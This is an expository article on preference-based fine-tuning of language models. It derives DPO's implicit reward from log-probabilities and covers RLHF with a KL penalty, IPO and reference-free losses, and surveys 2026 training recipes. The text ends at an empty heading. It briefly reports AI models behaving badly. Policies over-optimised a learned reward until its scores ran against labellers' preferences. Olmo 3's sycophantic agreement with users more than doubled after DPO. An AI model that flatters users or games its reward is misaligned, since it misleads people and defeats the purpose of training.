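# Model log-probabilities as implicit rewards in preference-based fine-tuning

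## How a language model scores text and how comparisons become rewards

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to any piece of text. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection. Then they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions or writes code in the way they want. In preference-based fine-tuning, each example is a comparison between two answers to the same request, with a label for the better one. Training on comparisons requires a number, called a reward, that is higher for the better answer. At first the reward came from a second neural network. Since 2023 developers have also been able to compute it from the probabilities that the language model itself gives to the two answers, which is called an implicit reward. The two answers can be chat replies, or a safe and a vulnerable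 version of the same code.

### From next-token probabilities to a log-probability

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the preceding tokens. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues adapted in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at each position it outputs 50,257 probabilities that add up to 1.

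The probability of a whole response follows from these steps by multiplication. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $N$ tokens and $\pi$ for the model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This is just the chain rule of probability, so nothing in it is approximate. It is awkward to compute with, though. A response of 300 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about $5 \times 10^{-91}$, which is too small for the number formats that neural networks normally use. Taking the logarithm (the natural one, here and below) turns the product into a sum:

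$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is the log-probability of the response. It is never positive, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response is under the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives code for computing it. The code runs the network once over the finished text, without generating anything new, then picks out the probability of each token that actually occurs, takes logs and adds them up.

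This example compares two responses to a prompt asking for the capital of France. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity the example omits the special token that ends a response.

| Response | Probability of each token | Sum of logs | Average log per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Paris. (5 tokens) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | −1.82 | −0.36 | 1.44 |
| Paris. (2 tokens) | 0.4, 0.5 | −1.61 | −0.80 | 2.24 |

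The short response has the higher sum, and the long one has the higher average. Both rankings are valid because the two scores measure different things. The sum measures how probable the whole response is, and each extra token can only lower it. The average measures how predictable the text is per token, and the five-token response's last three tokens raise its average because they are easy to predict.

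Perplexity, in the last column, is the average in another form. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{ppl}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\log \pi(y \mid x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 2.24 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Taking the log of both sides and multiplying by $-N$ gives the identity that connects the two scores:

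$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = -N \ln(\text{ppl}(y \mid x))$$

For the five-token response, the log-probability is $-5 \times \ln 1.44 = -1.82$, as in the table. If two responses have the same number of tokens, the one with the lower perplexity always has the higher log-probability. If the lengths differ, the two scores can rank the responses differently, so a study that reports perplexity may not support a claim about log-probability.

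### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A text that a model scores as likely is not necessarily good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that training a model to raise the log-probability of human-written examples does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. This training also raises the probability of poor examples along with good ones.

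So developers ask people to judge responses, mostly by comparing them rather than scoring each one. Ziegler and colleagues explain in a footnote that people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent, fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. The standard unit of data is a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Labellers can also rank a longer list of responses, which developers then split into pairs. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

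The labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, as did the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions against treating such labels as ground truth, because reasonable annotators may disagree and a labeller may favour a confident answer even when it is wrong. A reward that fits the labels perfectly would reproduce the labellers' biases.

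To get from pairs to rewards one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and almost everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Each strength can be written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward and can be any number. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, dividing top and bottom by the numerator then gives

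$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_2 - r_1}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first response's reward is 1 higher than the second's, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, so a labeller should choose the first response 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

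The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Comparison data therefore can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. The added constant can even vary from one prompt to the next, because the two responses in a pair always share a prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method built on implicit rewards, depends on this freedom.

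The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a single number, so it can't represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation to a more complicated feedback process. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that the model isn't necessary, because a reward only has to put responses in the right order. That seems right if the reward is only used to pick the best of several finished responses, since any score with the same order picks the same winner. The argument seems weaker for the training method that follows, which weighs the reward against a penalty, so the reward's size affects the result.

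### Fitting an explicit reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the two-stage method that came before implicit rewards. Its first stage fits an explicit reward model: a separate network whose only output is a score for a prompt and a response. The usual recipe starts from a language model and adds a small output layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Training then adjusts the network to make the labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, which amounts to minimising

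$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. With a margin of 0 the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 at a margin of 1 and rises to 1.31 at −1, where the model has the pair the wrong way round. For readers who know some statistics, this is logistic regression on reward differences.

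The loss does not determine the zero point of the scores, so developers set it afterwards by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged 0. A raw score of 2.3 from a reward model therefore means little by itself, and the natural test is how often the model scores the chosen response higher on pairs it was not trained on. The InstructGPT reward models did so on 72.4% of comparisons by the labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of comparisons by other labellers, so they had learned more than the quirks of particular people.

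Reward models also learn shortcuts. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human judges, so it was biased towards longer summaries.

### Training the policy under a KL penalty

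The second stage trains the language model itself. In reinforcement learning, the thing that chooses actions is called the policy. Here, the policy is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

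If developers did only this, the policy would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. So they add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a fixed copy that is usually the policy as it was at the start of this stage. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

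In words, draw responses from the policy, take the policy's log-probability of each minus the reference model's, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It grows quickly if the policy often writes things that the reference model finds very improbable. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

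The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how much expected reward must rise to offset each unit of KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Changing these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a KL divergence of 0.37. This raises the objective from 0.5 to 0.72 if beta is 0.5, but lowers it to 0.16 if beta is 2, in which case keeping the original probabilities is better.

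Ziegler and colleagues combined this penalty with a reward model learned from human comparisons of text. They used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a few responses and to keep its output close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, the labellers judged only style, so they also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

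Stiennon and colleagues later measured the effect of weakening the penalty. They trained summarization policies against one reward model with different values of beta and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. This is good evidence that a learned reward is reliable only near its training data. Lambert, in the November 2026 version of the book, still describes a KL penalty against a reference model as part of most RLHF implementations, though RLHF is now one step in a longer training process.

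The method works. Labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on examples. But the method takes a lot of computation and is complicated to run. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train a larger policy this way, with 6.7 billion parameters (a GPU-day is one GPU, the chip used for such training, running for one day). Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the standard setup keeps four models in memory at once.

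One of those four only scores text, which a language model can already do. The summarization project includes an early test of whether a language model's log-probability could serve as that score. On pairs of summaries written by a model trained only on examples, labellers preferred the summary with the higher log-probability 61.9% of the time. A reward model of the same size matched their choice 70.8% of the time. On pairs written by the feedback-trained policy, log-probability did no better than chance, while the reward models were right about 62% of the time. Using a larger language model did not reliably help. The longer summary had the higher log-probability in only about 28% of pairs, since each additional token adds a negative number to the sum and so tends to lower the score of longer text.

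So the raw log-probability is a poor substitute for a reward model. But those scores came from models that had not been trained on comparisons, and they were not corrected for how short or common the text was. The KL penalty already contains the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. If training on preference pairs adjusted that ratio directly, could the policy's probabilities replace the reward model?

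## How Direct Preference Optimization turns log-probabilities into a reward

Under certain assumptions, a model's log-probabilities can serve as a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective and rearranges it to calculate, from a policy and a reference model, the reward for which that policy would be optimal. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits this reward to preference pairs, using the same loss that developers use for an explicit reward model. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

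### Solving for the optimal policy

Take the objective for a single prompt $x$. The expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over responses from the policy, so they fit under one expectation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy is best:

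$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - r(x,y)/\beta\Big]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the last two terms combine into a single logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\big(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the product inside the second logarithm isn't a probability distribution, because its values over all possible responses need not add up to 1. They add up to some other number, the partition function:

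$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Dividing the product by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, which the derivation names $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, we only need to minimise the KL divergence. Its minimum is zero, reached when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

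The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example, the prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With beta at 0.5, the formula gives 0.88 and 0.12. With beta at 2, it gives 0.62 and 0.38, which is much closer to the reference model.

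### Reading the reward off the policy

With two responses this is easy. With real text nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible response. GPT-2's vocabulary alone allows about $10^{1410}$ different sequences of 300 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore don't use the formula to compute a policy from a reward. They take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward instead:

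$$r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The difference in brackets is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. In the toy example, with beta at 0.5, the log-ratio term is 0.28 for the better response and −0.72 for the worse one. The term with $Z(x)$ is 0.72 for both, so the terms add up to 1 and 0, the rewards we started from.

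The intractable term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is a constant of the kind that makes no difference under the Bradley-Terry model. Subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's removes it:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

What remains on the right is four log-probabilities and a constant. Two language models can produce these numbers by reading the two finished responses.

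The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown $\pi^*$ stands ($\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters). Its implicit reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

and the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of a separate network's score, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

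In RLHF, developers fix a reward and then search for the policy that is optimal for it, whereas a DPO policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward throughout training. DPO training changes that reward until it fits the preference labels.

### A worked example

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Suppose beta is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and the two responses in a preference pair have the following log-probabilities before and after training.

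| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −50 | −48 |
| Log-probability under the trained policy | −49 | −52 |
| Log of the ratio | 1 | −4 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × log ratio) | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The reward margin is $0.1 - (-0.4) = 0.5$. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, so the policy now implies a 62% probability that a labeller would pick the chosen response. The loss is $-\ln 0.62 = 0.47$. Before training, both rewards were 0, so the implied probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

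The reference model gave the rejected response about 7 times ($e^2$) the probability of the chosen one. This gap didn't raise the pair's initial loss, because the loss depends only on changes from the reference model's probabilities. Four fifths of the margin comes from the rejected response becoming less probable, while the chosen one has become only slightly more probable. The loss would be the same if the same margin were split differently.

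### The gradient and its weights

Training adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the negative of its gradient. Write $m$ for the reward margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's terms are constants, so the gradient of $m$ contains only the policy's two log-probabilities. Multiplying the two pieces gives

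$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

The term in square brackets gives the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, according to the implicit reward, that a labeller would prefer the rejected response. Every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training. In the worked example, the weight has dropped to 0.38. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05 and barely affects training any more, whereas a pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order, with a margin of −3, has a weight of 0.95.

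Direct Preference Optimization gives larger weights to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the opposite order from the label. This includes pairs whose labels are wrong, because the formula doesn't account for whether a label is correct.

The weight is also the only place where the reference model enters the gradient. Without the weight, training would push the two log-probabilities apart at a constant rate and never stop. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that does this, raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. On summarization prompts, the resulting model kept repeating the word "when". They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation of the rejected responses' likelihood. This seems right, because a log-probability has no lower limit and nothing in such a loss stops training from reducing it further.

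### What the implicit reward measures

Like any reward fitted to comparisons, the implicit reward is fixed only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such constants, and prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that if $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1. Writing the reward in this form therefore loses no generality, because every reward function has an equivalent that some policy can express.

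The requirement that the policy's probabilities add up to 1 sets the constant in the implicit reward for each prompt, regardless of the responses' quality. Implicit rewards are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If an answer to one prompt has an implicit reward of 0.1 and an answer to another has −0.4, these values don't show which answer is better.

A high implicit reward means that a response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, not that it is probable. If the trained policy in the worked example had assigned log-probabilities of −49.5 to the chosen response and −48.5 to the rejected one, the margin would be a positive 0.1 even though the rejected response was still more probable under the policy. The average implicit reward over responses that the policy itself generates equals beta times the policy's KL divergence from the reference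 model, which is never negative. This average therefore shows how far training has moved the policy, but not whether the move improved it.

In the extreme case, where a model is its own reference, the ratio is 1 for every response and its logarithm is 0. The implicit reward is therefore zero everywhere, as *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) notes. This holds however well the model distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A downloaded model has log-probabilities but no implicit reward until someone picks a different model to compare it with. To check whether it favours safe code over vulnerable code, one has to examine its log-probabilities directly or choose a second model.

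### What beta does

In the KL-penalised objective, beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it multiplies the log-ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. For a margin of 1 with beta at 0.1, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has to grow from its value under the reference model by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. With beta at 0.5, a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, is enough. A larger beta therefore lets the policy satisfy the labels while staying closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarization and 0.1 by default elsewhere.

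The standard account of beta describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that beta also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap in log ratios is $-\beta/2$. Halving beta then halves the update, which with a simple optimizer amounts to halving the learning rate.

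To see what this does in practice, Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one preference dataset with several values of beta and a fixed learning rate. On the standard account, the smallest beta should have allowed the largest departure from the reference model. But at 0.0005 the model hardly moved. The KL divergence was largest at 0.002, at 0.83 per token, and was down to 0.54 at 0.01. Kruzhilov explains the pattern by supposing that training effectively stops on a pair once its gradient falls below some threshold $\tau$. Solving for the gap in log ratios at that point gives

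$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

for values of beta above $2\tau$. Below $2\tau$ the gradient is under the threshold from the outset and training never gets going. The gap peaks at a beta of about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks from there on.

These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. Optimizers that rescale their steps, such as AdamW, hide part of the effect, although Kruzhilov also finds it with AdamW at very small values of beta. In a denser sweep, the peak was near 0.003, far below 0.1, so the usual advice (raise beta to stay closer to the reference model) still seems sound over the range most people use. In practice, the results matter more for monitoring training than for choosing beta. The loss depends only on beta times the gap, so a gap of 5 with beta at 0.1 and a gap of 1 with beta at 0.5 both give a loss of 0.47. Runs with different betas can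 therefore have nearly identical loss curves but differ several-fold in their KL divergence from the reference model.

### What the derivation assumes

The Bradley-Terry model comes in at the step where $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues show that $Z(x)$ also cancels for rankings of several responses under the Plackett-Luce model, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-response case. It matters more whether preferences are as uncertain as the model assumes. If labellers would always pick the same response from a pair, only an infinite difference in reward fits their behaviour exactly, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, consider this the usual situation and argue that DPO then overfits the pairs and gives the KL penalty too little weight.

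Solving for $\pi^*$ also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, as if the model had a separate parameter for every response to every prompt. A neural network has far fewer parameters than that, so changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds only the closest reward that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. They also show that the equivalence with RLHF can fail, which affects how well the implicit reward judges new answers.

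Then there is coverage, meaning that the data include the kinds of responses that the trained policy might produce. Suppose the data compared every possible response to a prompt with every other. The margins would then determine each response's log ratio up to one shared constant, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, they would determine the constant too. Real datasets contain a few responses per prompt, often just two. Jiang and colleagues point out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. In the worked example, the trained policy could just as well have given −60 and −63 instead of −49 and −52. The margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.47, but the chosen response would be about 22,000 times less probable than under the reference model, and the loss does not determine which other responses would gain the lost probability.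 (Chosen responses do often become less probable in practice, though usually not for so simple a reason.)

Beta in DPO restrains the policy less than the KL penalty does in RLHF. In RLHF, the policy generates responses throughout training, and the penalty applies to all of them. In standard DPO, the policy generates nothing during training, so the loss does not measure drift towards responses outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues reduce this risk by having the reference model generate both responses in each pair. When the pairs come from another model, they first fine-tune on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference, so that the data are at least typical of the reference model.

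### From the first experiments to current training recipes

The assumptions never hold exactly, so whether the method works has to be tested. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure both the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Both methods maximise the same objective, so those PPO runs fell short of the optimum, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

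On the summarization task from Stiennon and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. When human judges compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time, but they agreed with one another on only 65% of those comparisons. These results are decent evidence that DPO could match PPO at that scale, but weak evidence that it was better. DPO's clearest advantage was lower memory use, since Xiao and colleagues count two models in memory for DPO and four for PPO.

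Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that people needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two open models released that autumn, then prompted a lot of research on the method.

Developers still use DPO in 2026, usually as one stage among several. The Allen Institute for AI has used the same sequence for two generations of its open models: supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this sequence for OLMo 2. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) apply it both to models that reason at length before answering and to models that answer directly, and they report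 gains at every stage for the reasoning models.

The preference pairs used in DPO often involve no human judgement. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs consist of a chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so the label records only which model wrote the text. After the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users had more than doubled, and later reinforcement learning did not undo this. Because the implicit reward fits whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, training on such labels can reinforce habits nobody meant to reward.

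Other developers use DPO as the last training stage. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small models from the French company Mistral. The versions that answer directly go through supervised fine-tuning and then online DPO, while the reasoning versions have a stage of reinforcement learning in between. In online DPO, the current policy generates two new responses to each prompt during training, and a separate reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss weights both orderings by these probabilities instead of treating one response as the certain winner. The developers also rescale the loss to make it less sensitive to beta. They found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. The online version directly addresses the coverage problem, but it needs an explicit reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid.

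*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar online stage for a model that handles both text and images, and reports that this stage reduced the share of responses that never end to 3.8%. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a family of Hebrew models. The direct-answer versions get a full pass of DPO over the data after supervised fine-tuning, while the reasoning versions get only 30 steps of DPO, after reinforcement learning.

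Nvidia's practice differs from model to model. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) uses a DPO loss, combined with a second loss that scores each response separately, between supervised fine-tuning and four rounds of reinforcement learning. The labels are based on whether each answer was correct. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the same month, lists three stages of reinforcement learning, ending with RLHF, but does not list DPO. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia combined supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with distillation from several specialised teacher models.

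These recipes are all published, so they can't show what the developers of the strongest closed models do. They do show that developers sometimes choose other methods even where DPO would be easy to use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe from September, took only the prompts from a public preference dataset and ran reinforcement learning against a public reward model, so that the reward would act on the policy's own responses and not on a fixed set of pairs.

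## Choices in computing the score: reference model, length and loss

DPO scores a response by subtracting its log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the trained model. Other methods leave out the reference model and compare the trained model's log-probabilities for the two responses, sometimes after dividing each by the response's length. Papers often call any of these scores the model's preference, but which response in a pair scores higher can depend on the method.

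### Three comparisons of one pair

Take a preference pair whose chosen response has 40 tokens and whose rejected response has 20. The numbers are invented.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −60 | −36 | −24 | rejected |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −66 | −37 | −29 | – |
| Log of the ratio | 6 | 1 | 5 | chosen |
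| Policy's average log-probability per token | −1.5 | −1.8 | 0.3 | chosen |

The rejected response has the higher raw log-probability, by 24, because it is half as long. The chosen response has the higher log-ratio, because training has raised its log-probability by 6 and the rejected one's by only 1. The chosen response also has the higher per-token average. The pair is therefore an error under ranking accuracy, which uses raw log-probabilities, but a success under reward accuracy, which uses DPO's implicit reward.

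The log-ratio result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model had given the two responses log-probabilities of −58 and −40, the log-ratios would be −2 and 4. The comparison would then favour the rejected response, even with the same policy.

Such disagreements are common. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. Among the training pairs in which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability per token in almost half. So a statement that a model prefers safe code, for example, is hard to interpret unless we know which comparison it refers to.

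### IPO: a squared loss with a fixed target

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) keeps DPO's log-ratios but changes the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from the problem of near-certain preferences. If labellers always pick one response over another, only an infinite difference in reward fits their choices. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta, so the KL penalty has no effect.

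Small samples make this worse. If 80% of people prefer one response, all three labellers in a sample of three will choose it about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). With a single label per pair, every preference looks certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF has less of this problem in practice because developers regularise the explicit reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

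They also show what RLHF and DPO maximise when the Bradley-Terry model holds. If $q$ is the probability that one response beats another, both methods maximise the average of $\log(q/(1-q))$, minus the KL penalty. On this scale, raising $q$ from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth 2.3, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. IPO uses $q$ itself, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty always keeps some force. For a dataset of pairs this leads to the loss

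$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With beta at 0.1, IPO's target for the gap in log-ratios is 5. The pair in the table has exactly this gap, so its IPO loss is zero, whereas its DPO loss is 0.47 and would keep falling as the gap grew. If the gap reached 8, training with IPO would reduce it toward 5.

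Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and labellers always prefer the first. DPO drives the first response's probability to 1 for every beta. IPO stops at $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.73 for a beta of 0.5 and 0.56 for a beta of 2. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in small simulations with three or four possible actions, but did not train a language model. Their mathematical argument about overfitting is convincing, but it doesn't show that this kind of overfitting is what limits DPO in practice, since developers usually stop training long before the probabilities reach 0 or 1.

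IPO also doesn't guarantee that the policy's raw probabilities rank the pair correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability. This happens whenever the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability. In the table, the reference model favours it by 29, so a gain of 5 is far too small to reverse the ranking.

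### Removing the reference model

Two early methods train on the raw log-probabilities. SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) has the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The first term falls to zero once the chosen response leads by $\delta$. The second is a supervised term, with weight $\lambda$, that raises the probability of the chosen response. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) has the same supervised term but uses the logistic loss:

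$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

CPO's first term is the DPO loss with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. Removing the reference model saves memory, but it changes how pairs are weighted at the start of training. DPO starts every pair with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, whereas under CPO with beta at 0.1, a pair that began with the policy's log-probabilities in the table would have a margin of −2.4 and a weight of 0.92, largely because its chosen response is longer.

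### How length enters the score

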